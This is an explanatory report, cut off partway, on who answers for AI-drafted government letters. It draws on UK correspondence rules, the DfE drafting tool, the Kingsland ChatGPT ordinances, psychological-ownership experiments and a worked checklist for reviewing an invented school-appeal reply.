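# Who answers for official letters drafted by AI: senders, reviewers and the organisation when the system is lightly steered

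## How official letters were written and signed before AI drafting

Government departments, councils and legislators' offices spend a good deal of time answering mail. Their replies are known as public correspondence, which covers the letters, emails and portal messages they send to members of the public, or to their representatives, in answer to an enquiry, complaint or request. Some of these bodies now use AI to write the first draft. A member of staff checks the draft and sends it, often having contributed little beyond pasting in the incoming letter. If a reply is wrong, several parties could plausibly answer for it, including the employee who sent it, the person whose name is at the bottom, the official who runs the drafting tool and the organisation as a whole.

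Officials wrote letters for other people to sign long before AI drafting, and that practice explains much of what people still expect from an official reply. British central government is a convenient example because it publishes its rules and figures.

### From intake to dispatch

The Cabinet Office's *Guide to Handling Correspondence* (2021), the rulebook for UK departments, divides incoming mail into two kinds. Ministerial correspondence needs a reply from a minister and includes letters from Members of Parliament (MPs), peers (members of the House of Lords) and members of the devolved parliaments and assemblies. Departments label letters from the public and organisations "Treat Official", and officials answer them.

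A retired woman who cannot work out how a pension rule applies to her might write to her MP. When the MP forwards her letter to the Department for Work and Pensions, it becomes ministerial correspondence. A large proportion of MPs' letters to departments start this way, according to Public Digital's *Why the UK Government correspondence system fails citizens*, an account by a former civil servant who drafted perhaps 100 replies for ministers in four years.

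A department first logs the letter. The Department for Transport's *The Write Stuff* (2018), a blog post about an early attempt to automate this work, describes staff copying names and addresses from scanned letters into a database, which was slow and error-prone. Then someone has to find the right official to write the reply. This can be difficult because people change jobs, some letters need answers from several teams, and some subjects are hard to assign. The department's developers trained a neural network on about 5,000 parliamentary questions, and it picked the right team about 90% of the time. It could not pick the right person because most officials answered fewer than ten items a year, too few for the network to learn from. So the typical drafter, at least at Transport, was an official who worked on the subject and occasionally had to write to someone about it.

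If a letter reaches the wrong department, that department has one working day to ask the right one to take it. The other department then has three working days to respond for ministerial mail and five for public mail. The department holding the letter remains responsible for the case until the other accepts it, so there is always a department responsible for the letter.

Drafters usually work from standard lines, which are wording and facts cleared in advance for public use. Each policy team keeps a script of these as bullet points, and the drafter picks out the relevant ones, as the former civil servant at Public Digital recalls. When many people send the same or nearly the same letter as part of a campaign, a department can use one standard reply for all of them. Where a letter touches on another department's work, the drafter asks that department for a contribution, and the final reply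 must make clear which department or minister is responsible for the part outside its sender's remit.

The draft then goes through clearance, the check it must pass before it goes for signature. The Cabinet Office asks for replies that are "clear, accurate, and helpful" and that answer all or most of the points in the incoming letter. Contributions from other departments must pass the same check. The Home Office's *Handling MPs’ and ‘treat as official’ correspondence for CC cases* (2013), instructions for its criminal casework staff, set targets of 12 days for the draft and 20 days for the whole reply, which left about eight days for everything after drafting.

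A minister then signs, or a duty minister if the usual one is away. A letter from a Privy Counsellor (a member of the monarch's formal body of advisers, to which senior politicians belong) customarily gets a reply from another Privy Counsellor. An official may answer an MP only in limited circumstances, such as when an agency's chief executive replies to a letter about its day-to-day running. These rules deal with rank and availability, and do not require the signatory to know the case. The signed reply goes to the MP's office, normally by email, and quotes the constituent's full address so that the MP can tell whose problem it concerns.

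### Responsibility, accountability and liability

An official drafts the reply to the pensioner's MP, a minister signs it and a department sends it. The drafter and the signatory may belong to different organisations. HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, drafts replies about its own policy for Treasury ministers to sign, and the Cabinet Office's *Data on responses to correspondence from MPs and Peers in 2025* (2026) lists 737 such cases for the year. To work out who answers for a letter like that, it helps to separate three ideas that people often treat as one.

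Responsibility for a task is the duty to do it. The official who receives the pensioner's letter from the correspondence unit is responsible for drafting the reply, even if no one ever asks about it.

The standard account of accountability comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht University. It defines accountability as a relation between an actor, which may be a person or an organisation, and a forum, which may be a superior, a parliament, a court, an ombudsman or an audit office. The actor must be obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum must be able to ask questions and pass judgment, and it must be possible for the actor to face consequences. A minister who has to defend a misleading letter before Parliament meets all these conditions, because MPs can ask how the error happened, condemn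 it and, in a bad enough case, call for the minister's resignation.

For a relation to count as accountability, consequences need only be possible, and they can come from outside the forum. Many ombudsmen cannot enforce their findings, but they can expose a failure and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. A department that reports how quickly it answers letters is being transparent, but it becomes accountable for its speed only when a particular forum can question it and judge the answer. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes this institutional relation from the use of "accountable" as praise for an official. For a disputed letter, the institutional relation matters.

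Liability is legal responsibility to remedy a harm. Suppose the reply gave the pensioner a wrong deadline, she lost money by relying on it, and a court ordered the department to compensate her. The department would be liable even if no minister had faced a question about the letter. Bovens notes that most Western countries accept that organisations, usually including public bodies, can be liable in civil and administrative law. A court can therefore hold the department liable without first establishing which official wrote the wrong deadline.

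The three often fall on different people. A junior official can be responsible for a draft without ever appearing before Parliament, and a minister can be accountable for a letter that somebody else wrote. When many people have contributed to an outcome, outsiders struggle to tell who did what. Bovens discusses this as the problem of many hands and describes four ways for a forum to deal with it. The forum can hold the organisation itself to account. It can hold the person at the top to account, who then takes the blame for everyone below. It can make any one member answer for the whole, which Bovens thinks is hard to defend morally outside small collegiate bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each person on their own contribution. Bovens considers this last approach the most morally adequate because it keeps blame in proportion, but in most public organisations the person at the top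 officially answers for everyone below.

### Why the arrangement worked

Holding a minister responsible for a letter someone else wrote is tolerable only because somebody further down can give the reasons for what it says. A minister who has taken the blame in public can question the department, where each manager answers to the one above and can question the one below. If an MP objected to a sentence in the pensioner's letter, the minister's office could ask the policy team, which could ask the drafter. The drafter had read the incoming letter, knew the file or could consult it, and could explain why the sentence was there. If the sentence came from the standard lines, the team that had approved those lines could defend it.

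The former civil servant at Public Digital thinks that many replies, perhaps most, fell well short of the Cabinet Office's standard. Scripts made junior staff feel safe, but the lines in them explained and championed existing policy, so people who had written about their own circumstances got a general statement that answered their question partly or not at all. New drafters learned to follow the template and move on. This is one person's experience, and there are no official figures to check it against, because the annual data on replies to MPs and peers measure only how quickly departments answer. Without figures on how often human-drafted letters contained mistakes, it is difficult to tell whether AI drafting does better or worse.

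Steering is what people supply to shape a draft before the writing starts: the facts, the position to take, instructions, sources and limits. In the traditional chain described in the account, most of the position and the limits came from the standard lines, while the drafter added the facts of the case and decided which lines applied. A drafter who copied three bullet points without much thought steered the letter very little, and this was happening well before language models.

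Role clarity means that each person knows what they must do, what they may decide and what they will answer for. The transfer rule gives departments something close to this, since a case belongs to the department that holds it until another accepts it. The drafter with the bullet points may have had less clarity. Someone who believes that anything in the script is safe to use may not realise that they are also responsible for checking that it fits the letter.

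### The volume of mail

UK departments and agencies received 181,927 pieces of correspondence from MPs and peers in 2025, according to the Cabinet Office. That was almost 500 a day and 31% more than in 2024. They answered 71% within 20 working days, the longest deadline the rules allow. More than a third, 62,642 items, went to the immigration and border services. These figures exclude letters that members of the public send directly to departments, which can be far more numerous. The Department for Transport put its total at around 70,000 items a year in 2018, counting questions from MPs along with letters and emails from the public. In 2025 it received 6,625 letters from MPs and peers, though the different years make the comparison rough. The department estimated that its mail took about 12,000 hours a year, assuming a conservative ten minutes to log, draft and send each item.

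AI has also made it easier for people to write to government services. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) provide the broadest evidence of the effects in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*. They searched 2,288 candidate services across 12 countries for surges in demand that AI might have caused, and kept only those where a government body or a reputable outside source had linked a change in demand to AI. That left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions, and government officials made the link in 58 of them. Some German social courts, for example, largely attributed a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to claims written with AI. In almost all the cases, people used a language model to produce the text and handled the rest themselves. Some services received more requests, and others received longer or more complicated ones, which also take more time to answer.

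Schmitz and his co-authors say that their method cannot show cause or measure the size of AI's effect. They included only cases where somebody had already blamed AI, so their count also cannot show how common such surges are. Many of the cases concern court claims, benefits or public consultations rather than ordinary letters.

Less precise reports from British offices that handle the mail also suggest that correspondence is growing. Thomas (2026), in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*, reported that Newport City Council had described a "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints that is "only growing". Davey (2026), in *The Slop Gap*, draws on 18 months' experience in an MP's office and cites a 2026 survey in which MPs' staff estimated that email had doubled in a year. Some of this growth has causes other than AI. Davey describes campaign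 emails that a constituent can send in under a minute by clicking a button, and that take an office hours to answer even in bulk. Lilly (2026), in *Casework Crisis*, finds that requests for help with individual problems are also growing, so much that they keep MPs from their other work.

There are also reasons not to attribute too much of this to AI. Two surveys of the council officers who handle freedom of information requests, in 2025 and 2026, suggest that relatively few requesters use it, though Worthy adds, in *Written Evidence* to a parliamentary committee, that it puts more strain on a system already under pressure. Letters from MPs and peers jumped in 2025, but the total did not exceed the 206,515 that departments received in 2023 (Watts, 2026, *The correspondence system is adrift from its purpose*). The workload has clearly grown since 2024, but how much of the growth comes from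 AI is still uncertain.

Organisations under this kind of pressure have an obvious reason to automate their replies. The Caerphilly Observer reported that one council's complaints policy asks residents to review AI-assisted content carefully before submitting it, and also allows the council to use AI to draft correspondence. At the Department for Education, staff using the *Correspondence Drafter* copy in the request, press run and review the proposed reply. If an MP later objects to a sentence in such a reply, the minister's office can still ask the official who accepted it, but that official may never have had a reason for the sentence. The tool can generate an explanation on request, but it is under no obligation to give an honest account, and no forum can impose consequences on it. The traditional chain relied on a drafter who could answer for the words, and it is not obvious who does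 so when the drafter is an AI system.

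## How drafting tools produce a reply, and how little the sender may steer

Whether anyone can explain an AI-drafted letter depends a good deal on what went into it. The Department for Education (DfE), which is responsible for schools in England, has published a fairly detailed record, dated December 2025, of its pilot of a tool called Correspondence Drafter. The department receives about 1,000 external queries a month that need a response and expects the finished tool to handle 800 of them. Schools Week's *DfE plans to use AI to help answer your emails* reported early in 2026 that the department would soon use the tool for some public correspondence, and that it was unclear whether this would include formal complaints.

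### From pasted email to draft

Suppose a parent writes to ask whether she can take her son out of school for a family funeral abroad. A member of staff copies the body of her email into a text box and presses run. The tool searches the department's briefing packs for relevant passages and gives them to GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, which writes a reply laid out as an email. The member of staff reads the draft, edits it where needed and copies the text into a new email. They check it once more, add the parent's address and send it. That makes them the sender, the person who accepts a draft and causes it to go out.

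Engineers call the search step retrieval. Without it, a language model would answer from whatever it learned in training, which might be out of date or concern schools in another country. Before any email arrives, software typically cuts the briefing packs into passages, and a second model converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents roughly what the passage is about. Passages on similar subjects get similar vectors even if they share few words. When the parent's email comes in, the tool converts it into a vector too and finds the passages whose vectors are closest. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors *a* and *b*, *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. GPT-4o then receives the email and the closest passages and writes from those passages.

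The model therefore works from a few passages rather than the whole pack. If the search finds the general rule on attendance but misses the paragraph on exceptional circumstances, every sentence of the draft could be correct, and the parent would still not learn that she can ask the head teacher for leave. The sender might easily miss the omission because nothing in the draft marks it.

Policy teams maintain the packs, which contain the department's standard lines. The trial version drew on four documents, and the full version will draw on about 400, each 20 to 200 pages long, or at least 8,000 pages in total. One of the four trial documents is a brief on free schools (state schools outside council control) from June 2024, the month before a general election changed the government. The model cannot reliably detect whether ministers have since dropped a line, so if policy teams have not updated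 the pack, a draft may repeat the old line.

DfE developers restricted the model to the packs to stop it inventing material. If an email is unrelated to the topics in them, the tool displays a message that the information is not available. That should help with letters on unfamiliar subjects. It may not help when the packs cover the subject, such as attendance, but don't answer the question, because the search would still find passages on that subject and the model could turn them into a polite, general reply. Human drafters who relied on scripts often wrote similar replies.

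Senders can steer the draft through a box for contextual information and controls for tone and intended audience. A sender who knows that the parent has already written twice could put that in the box. But the tool will produce a complete letter even if the box is empty, and the department's own description of the process includes no step between pasting and pressing run.

### Drafting time and checking time

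According to DfE, drafting a reply used to take about 30 minutes and should now take about one, which would save nearly 390 hours a month across 800 queries. The record does not include a figure for how long it takes to check a draft, so it is hard to say how much of the saving is real.

The old half hour included looking through the briefing documents, so the drafter had to read the source to write the letter. The new sender receives the text without having done that reading and must do it afterwards to check the draft properly. An extra ten minutes of checking per letter would use up about a third of the saving, and an extra half hour would use up all of it. Jen Persson, director of the campaign group Defend Digital Me, told Schools Week that AI rarely reduces the time and effort of drafting correspondence, though the article cites no measurements. The department had little evidence of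 its own at that stage, as it had compared the tool's output with expected answers but had not yet tested the tool with the people who would use it.

### A scale of steering

Official descriptions of drafting tools tend to focus on the final check. In the Department for Transport's parliamentary answer *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a minister described a small pilot in which AI wrote first drafts of replies to letters from the public, and officials checked and finalised them. The answer does not cover what the officials entered into the tool before it wrote the drafts.

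Logs of real prompts are more helpful here. *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) draws on thousands of pages of them, which two news organisations obtained through public records requests. It focuses on Bellingham and Everett because those cities answered the requests fastest and most fully. Its examples therefore show the range of what officials do, but not how often they do it.

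Everett's communications manager called text AI-generated if a chatbot produces it "out of thin air", and AI-assisted if it draws on existing documents or people have substantially changed it. By that definition, every letter from the DfE tool would count as AI-assisted, since it draws on briefing packs, even if the sender contributed nothing. What the sender supplied is a better guide to who can answer for a letter. The table below runs from the most steering to the least.

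| What the sender does | Facts come from | Position comes from | Tone comes from | Omissions come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the letter and asks AI to polish it | Sender | Sender | Sender's instruction, carried out by the model | Sender, unless the rewording drops something |
| Gives the facts and the position | Sender, with the model filling gaps | Sender | Sender or model | Sender and model |
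| Types a one-line instruction | Incoming letter and model | Model, unless the line states one | Sender, if the line mentions it | Model |
| Pastes the letter and presses run | Standard lines | Standard lines | Tool's built-in prompt | Standard lines, search settings and model |
| Opens a draft that appeared unasked | Standard lines or model | Standard lines or model | Tool's built-in prompt | As above, plus the rules on which letters get a draft |
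| Nothing: the message goes out by itself | Standard lines or model | Standard lines or model | Tool's built-in prompt | As above, with nobody to notice |

An Everett employee asked ChatGPT to put a letter in the mayor's voice and make it "a little more collaborative and less aggressive in tone". The letter already existed, so a person had settled its facts and position. Such edits can still change a letter's meaning, for example by making a firm refusal sound like a possible yes, but the employee had the original to compare with the new version.

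A Bellingham employee answering a journalist's question about union organising told a drafting tool what position to take. The reply was to say "We respect the process" and "support our staff", in a neutral tone. In other cases, the sender decides some of the content and leaves the rest to the tool. When the Lummi Nation, a Native American tribe, applied for a state grant, the Bellingham mayor's assistant gave ChatGPT the funding call and asked it to write a letter of support that included some facts about violence in Native communities. The office had decided to support the application, but it left the choice of facts to the chatbot. About half the sentences in the final letter fully or partly matched ChatGPT's draft.

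With a one-line instruction, the sender contributes much less. When an elderly man in Bellingham wrote that he could not afford his utility bills, an official pasted his email into ChatGPT and asked for "a sympathetic response". The draft thanked him and told him "I hear your frustration". As Sanford describes the prompt, it specified the tone but not what help the city could offer. Everett's mayor sent a member of Congress a letter asking him to co-sponsor a bill on police drones. ChatGPT had written the whole letter from a three-sentence prompt by one of her staff. The letter went out in the mayor's name, but she could not remember whether anyone had told her where the text came from. Her staff had chosen the request, but most of the argument for it came from ChatGPT.

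The DfE tool needs no instruction beyond the pasted email. A tool with even less steering would produce drafts without anyone asking for them. *Correspondence Triage*, from the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), describes a tool that comes close to this. It runs on every email that reaches the correspondence mailbox, an average of 30,540 a month since March 2024. It may suggest a standard reply to repeat enquiries, but it does not write responses, and staff still prepare and sign off every letter.

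Even so, the FCDO tool's suggestions affect what a correspondent receives. One component sorts emails into those to forward, those to answer with a standard reply and those to log as normal cases. It is about 60% accurate, up from about 34% for an earlier model. Another predicts whether an email needs any response, and it was right 90% of the time in testing. A mistake there could mean that someone gets no reply at all, so it is important that staff review the emails after the tool has sorted them. In the most automated systems, an AI agent reads the mailbox and answers by itself, so there is no human sender who can be asked about the reply.

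### Who steers when the sender does not

A draft is lightly steered when the sender supplied little or nothing beyond the incoming message or a one-line instruction. When a DfE employee pastes in the parent's email and presses run, the position in the reply comes from a policy team that may have written the relevant line months earlier. Developers decided how the search works and what the tool displays when it finds nothing. They, or whoever set their requirements, also chose the wording of the built-in prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with every email.

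These people steer many letters at once and usually see none of them. If a developer adds an instruction to keep replies under 200 words, every reply that would have been longer will lose something that no sender decided to leave out. An error in a standard line will appear in every letter that uses it. That could happen with human drafters too, but they had to pick each line from the script, which gave them at least a chance to notice that it did not fit.

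Somebody needs to be responsible for these choices. The system owner is the named official responsible for a drafting tool, its configuration and its monitoring. DfE names the deputy director of its Strategic Intelligence and Automation Unit as the tool's senior responsible owner, while policy teams look after the documents. An MP who objected to a sentence in a reply could therefore, in principle, find out which team wrote the line it was based on.

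The Bellingham official who asked for a sympathetic response had no such backing. ChatGPT was not working from the city's standard lines, and nobody at the city had prepared a prompt or tested the search. The model used its training and settings OpenAI had chosen for users in general to fill in what the official left open. Both senders steered lightly, but a policy team could defend much of the DfE letter, while probably nobody in Bellingham could have explained ChatGPT's wording.

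### Kingsland, Georgia

The fullest public record of light steering comes from Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people in the US state of Georgia. In autumn 2026 the reporter Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 records requests to local governments, asking for chatbot sessions used in producing laws. Kingsland's city manager, Lee Spell, handed over the complete history of his free ChatGPT account, 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) reports Hsieh's findings, much of which concern local laws and policies. These are weightier than letters and normally get more scrutiny.

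Spell began with routine tasks such as revising emails, according to *Vers des municipalités pilotées à l'IA ?* (Guillaud, 2026), a French summary of the investigation. Spell's use grew from a few sessions a week in 2024 to several exchanges almost every weekday by spring 2025, and the requests became more consequential. Some documents needed only one prompt. ChatGPT wrote a policy on the rights of pregnant workers in about 15 seconds. It also wrote a policy under Title VI, a federal anti-discrimination law, which the city adopted four days later with only the contact details changed, according to the AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026).

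In other sessions Spell did even less. In October 2025 he asked for rules on water backflow, where water runs the wrong way through the pipes. ChatGPT produced a draft and offered to turn it into a full ordinance, then to add a resolution setting fees, and then a guide for staff and customers. Spell replied "yes" each time, and the session took about three minutes. Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) recounts that the city approved the package almost unchanged two weeks later. The city's water superintendent later told Hsieh that a $25 annual registration fee in the package should have been a one-time charge. The superintendent did not recognise another of the fees, Downing reports in *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (2026).

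These offers resulted from how OpenAI had designed ChatGPT. From April 2025, more than half of its replies to Spell ended by proposing a specific next step. Spell did not accept every offer, Guillaud notes, but accepting several in a row could produce a complete set of rules. In the backflow session, the chatbot proposed the fee resolution and the guide and wrote the text of both.

The case that drew most attention began in December 2025, when Spell pasted data-centre rules proposed by another Georgia county into ChatGPT and asked it to rewrite them for Kingsland. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute, and the council passed the ordinance 3–0 in March 2026. Before the vote, one member praised the work and said, "I don't know who put it together". The ordinance limited large data centres to light and heavy industrial zones, although Kingsland has no heavy industrial zone. It also allowed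 the city manager to waive a requirement on cooling systems. The council later rescinded the ordinance.

Georgia law requires a public hearing before a zoning decision, but there had not been one. Spell learned of this in April at a meeting with Emily Floore of St. Marys Riverkeeper, a local environmental group. While writing her a follow-up email the same day, he told ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law". He has since maintained that a hearing may not have been necessary. *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026) places the prompt among Spell's replies to "outraged constituents", whereas Raw Story identifies Floore as the recipient.

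The email is the closest text in the investigation to public correspondence, and Spell steered it more than most. He gave ChatGPT something to reword and told it what impression to avoid, so there is little doubt that he was responsible for the impression the email gave. Responsibility for the backflow fee is harder to assign, because Spell submitted to the city a figure that he had not supplied and that the official in charge of water considered wrong. When Hsieh asked what certain terms in another resolution referred to, Spell answered that one would have to ask ChatGPT where they came from.

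Spell says in his defence that people review every ordinance and that AI is not running the city. If ChatGPT gives him a document that meets the city's needs without changes, he says, the city uses it. Kingsland has a small administration, and he often takes on work that a lawyer, a grant writer or a communications officer would do elsewhere. ChatGPT let him hand off some of this work and spend more time on construction projects.

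Chat logs do not record what happens after someone closes the window, so a three-minute session does not rule out a careful reading later. A good draft may also need no edits. But any review of these two documents was not thorough enough, at least in their case, because it let through a zone the city does not have and a fee its own superintendent disputes. One official's account cannot show how common this is. Spell was unusual in handing over his full chat history, while most of the other governments refused, were still searching or sent only a few screenshots.

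### Whether senders feel the text is theirs

Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, told Sanford that she reads AI drafts from top to bottom and probably changes a word or two. "I always feel like it is my word", she said. Experiments suggest that many people would not feel the words were theirs after contributing so little.

Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is yours, regardless of who legally owns it. Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, asked 31 people to produce stories of 150 to 200 words in four ways. In three, the participants wrote a prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, and in the fourth they wrote the story themselves. Afterwards they rated their sense of ownership from 1 to 7.

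| What participants wrote | Average felt ownership |
|---|---|
| A 3-word prompt | 1.80 |
| A prompt of 50 to 100 words | 3.90 |
| A prompt of 150 to 200 words | 4.57 |
| The whole story, without AI | 6.29 |

The score averages answers to four questions, one of which asked how responsible participants felt for the story. The four answers were closely related, so people who did not feel that a story was theirs tended not to feel responsible for it either. Writing the longest prompts took 8.4 minutes on average, nearly as long as the 9.5 minutes for writing the story unaided. Prompts of 50 to 100 words took 3.9 minutes, and their ownership score was more than double that of the three-word prompts. If the same holds for letters, which is uncertain, a few sentences of facts and position would noticeably increase the sender's sense of ownership and still save some time.

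Mental effort may matter more than prompt length to a sender's sense of ownership. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (Joshi and Vogel, 2025) reports an experiment in which 29 people had to hold down a button or move a slider repeatedly before they could submit a short prompt. The median prompt grew from 15 words to 35 with the button and 49 with the slider, and felt ownership rose from about 28 out of 100 to 41 and 47.5. Ownership was only weakly related to the number of words, and more strongly to how much mental effort people reported. In a second experiment, AI-generated suggestions pushed the median prompt to 150 words or more, but ownership was not significantly higher than without them. Everyone did the ordinary version first, so practice may explain part of the gain.

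This suggests that an office would gain little by making staff type more for its own sake. It also shows that felt ownership can mislead as a guide to responsibility. One participant reported "a slightly deeper connection" to a story because moving the slider had felt like work, although moving a slider does not help anyone explain a sentence.

People also sign text that they do not feel is theirs. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023), 30 people posted postcards from New York on a blog-style website. Each participant wrote one postcard, edited up to 30 words of an AI draft for another, chose a third from three AI drafts and simply received a fourth from the AI. They felt much less ownership of all three AI postcards than of the one they had written. But for each kind of AI postcard, only six or seven of the 30 credited the AI, and most of the others signed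 with their own names.

Editing a draft gave participants a greater sense of control than choosing or receiving one, but it did not significantly increase their sense of ownership. The sample was small, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, the editing task looks much like a sender tidying up a finished draft, and the result does not suggest that a few changes are enough to make people feel that a letter is theirs.

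In a second study, Draxler and colleagues gave 96 people postcards supposedly written by either an AI or a human ghostwriter. Participants were more inclined to say the text belonged to the ghostwriter when they thought the ghostwriter was human. The mismatch between who they felt owned the text and whose name was on the postcard was also larger in that case. This mismatch alone therefore does not distinguish AI drafting from the older practice of ministers signing letters that officials wrote.

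In a more recent study closer to office writing, *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) gave 176 people three tasks: an email without AI, a proposal with AI suggestions and a cover letter with an AI writing coach. On a 7-point scale, felt ownership was about 1.0 point lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 lower for the cover letter. Some of the difference may come from the type of document, because the email was always the task without AI. Half the participants received suggestions adapted to a sample of their own writing. They felt about 0.43 points more ownership than the other half, and their use of the AI's text was about five percentage points higher. A tool that imitates the mayor's style might therefore make her feel that a letter is hers even though she has supplied none of the facts.

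Experiments with stories and postcards may overstate how detached people feel from an AI-drafted official reply, because stories and postcards are personal. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) cites earlier research in which people felt more ownership of AI-written emails than of AI-written poems, and were willing to claim authorship of text they did not feel they owned. The story and postcard experiments measured how people felt, and did not test whether those who felt little ownership were worse at finding mistakes.

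## What the person who checks a draft must do

A reviewer, who is often also the sender, has to check each letter before it goes, even if the sender does not feel that the letter is theirs. DfE expects staff who use Correspondence Drafter to review each draft for "any mistakes, issues and ways it could be improved". This instruction covers everything, but gives a busy official little idea of where to look. The UK Government (2025), in its *Artificial Intelligence Playbook*, suggests using AI for first drafts of routine emails, and warns that language models can produce text that seems plausible but is factually wrong. A reviewer who checks only whether a draft sounds right will easily miss such errors.

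### An invented letter about a school appeal

The letter and draft in this example are invented, but the rules come from the *School Admission Appeals Code* (2022), which has the force of law in England.

A mother emails the Department for Education because an academy, a state school run by a trust rather than a council, has refused her daughter a place. She asks how to appeal and how long she has. She says a friend went to an appeal hearing last year and nobody let her friend finish a sentence. She also says she has barely slept since the refusal arrived. A member of staff pastes her email into a drafting tool and runs it.

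The draft thanks her for getting in touch and says that the department understands her disappointment. It explains that an independent panel will hear her appeal and that she must give her grounds in writing. It tells her to appeal "within 20 days" of the refusal, using the contact details in the refusal letter, and ends with "We will contact the school about your concerns." The letter is clear and polite but has three faults: the deadline is wrong, it omits how to complain if the panel handles the hearing badly, and nobody has authorised the promise to contact the school.

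A reviewer who wants to find all three has to make several different checks.

| Check | Reason for it | What it finds in this draft |
|---|---|---|
| Read the incoming letter before the draft | The draft can influence what the reviewer notices in the letter | The mother is worried about the hearing, though she asks no question about it |
| Confirm that the reply answers the letter | A general explanation can look like an answer | Both questions have an answer, but the worry has none |
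| Verify each fact against the file or current policy | Fluent text can be false or out of date | The wrong deadline |
| Look for what is missing | Nothing on the page marks a gap | The missing complaint route |
| Find any promise, decision or admission, and confirm the authority to make it | The recipient may rely on it | The promise to contact the school |
| Check personal data | Details may belong to another case or go to the wrong person | Nothing, provided the address is right |
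| Check the tone for a distressed writer | A correct letter can still cause hurt | Sympathy that would fit any refused parent |

### Working through the draft

A sender who has just pasted in the mother's email can easily skip it, because they may feel that they have already read it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, is a good reason to read the email properly before the draft. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in medicine, quotes the argument of Skitka and colleagues that automated cues make people less likely to seek out other information. A reviewer who starts with the draft may look at the email only long enough to confirm that it is about a school appeal, and miss the friend's hearing.

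AI drafts often miss what the person who wrote in needs to know. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* found limitations in how AI replies to patients' messages delivered information in 40% of general cases and 53% of clerical ones. The clerical messages are probably closer to the mother's question about deadlines, although a doctor's surgery differs from a government department.

A reviewer reading quickly would probably miss the wrong deadline, because the number 20 is familiar to anyone who handles these enquiries. The *School Admission Appeals Code* requires the admission authority, which for an academy is its trust, to give parents at least 20 school days to appeal from the date it notifies them of the refusal. That is at least four weeks, and longer if there is a school holiday, so the draft would give the mother at least eight days too few. The department cannot work out the exact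 date from her email, but the trust sets it and must include it in the refusal letter, so the reply should tell her to look there. Changing "20 days" to "20 school days" would make the sentence look more authoritative, but it could still be wrong because the trust may allow more time.

The reviewer also needs a current source to check the facts against. One of the four documents behind the DfE tool, a briefing pack on school admissions, has no date in its file name, unlike the other three. If the pack is out of date, comparing the draft with it will only confirm that the model copied an old line correctly. Policy in this area may well change. Parallel Parliament's *Schools* (2026) records that in April 2026 a minister confirmed the government's intention to consult later that year on the School Admissions Code, the companion to the appeals rules.

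Of the three faults, a quick read is most likely to catch the promise to contact the school, because the reviewer does not need to look anything up. But it sounds like ordinary courtesy, so it could still get through. It is unclear what contacting the school would achieve. An independent panel decides the appeal, and the rules prevent schools from supporting individual appeals at the hearing or by letter. The department may also have to investigate a complaint about that hearing later, which would be awkward if it had already intervened. Most seriously, the mother might wait to hear what the school said and let her deadline pass. An official might have a good reason to contact a school, but somebody with the authority to do so has to decide to, and somebody then has to make the call. The same check applies to sentences that admit fault or tell a person they qualify for something.

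Mistakes with personal data happen without AI too. The Department for Education's *Academies admission appeals complaints review* (2026) reports that, in some complaints the department upheld, the appeal panel's decision letter included information that seemed to relate to another appellant's case. Something similar could happen with a drafting tool if a sender left notes from the previous case in the box for contextual information. The reviewer should also ask whether the reply needs to repeat sensitive details, particularly if it will go to an MP's office first.

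Tone is harder to check against a rule. The former civil servant at Public Digital remembers some letters that told deeply personal stories of hardship and others that were angry tirades. Some participants in the government study *Using AI in consultations and correspondence* were highly sceptical about AI drafting external letters, which they thought needed more empathy than tasks such as data analysis. A campaigner told Schools Week that the DfE tool could not replicate the "necessary nuance and sensitivity". Adding sympathetic phrases may not help, since some doctors have complained that AI drafts are too nice. The mother would probably get more comfort from information about the hearing. The panel must let her state her case without unreasonable interruption, and she can bring a friend. A reviewer who noticed her worry could add both points in two sentences.

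### Why missing information is harder to find

The wrong deadline and the unauthorised promise are errors of commission, where the draft includes something false or unauthorised. The missing complaint route is an error of omission, where the draft leaves out something the reply needed.

The reviewer can check the deadline by looking up "20 days", but the draft has no equivalent phrase to look up for the complaint route. The reviewer has to work out what a good reply would contain and compare the draft with that. Here, they need to know that parents can complain about how a panel ran a hearing, and that the route depends on the type of school. Complaints about panels for maintained schools, which include those run by councils, go to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman. Complaints about academy panels go to the Secretary of State, and the Department for Education investigates them.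 The mother's email names the school but may not say which type it is, so the reviewer may have to find out. By the time they discover that the draft left out the department's own complaints service, they have redone a good part of the work that the tool was supposed to save.

A reviewer could verify every sentence in the draft and still miss that it does not explain how to complain. People also leave this information out when they write such letters themselves. The Department for Education received 284 complaints about academy appeal panels between April and November 2025, of which 120 were within its remit, and upheld 45. It found that some decision letters lacked accurate information about how to complain, although its review does not give the number of letters with each problem.

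### Can reviewing the output ever be enough?

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, studied the rules that New York's courts and bar associations have made for lawyers who use AI. Those rules rely heavily on careful human review, but Williams argues that for errors of omission, reviewing the output "cannot discharge the duty, even in principle". If the AI misses a controlling precedent, nothing in the document reveals the omission, so the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research, which goes beyond review.

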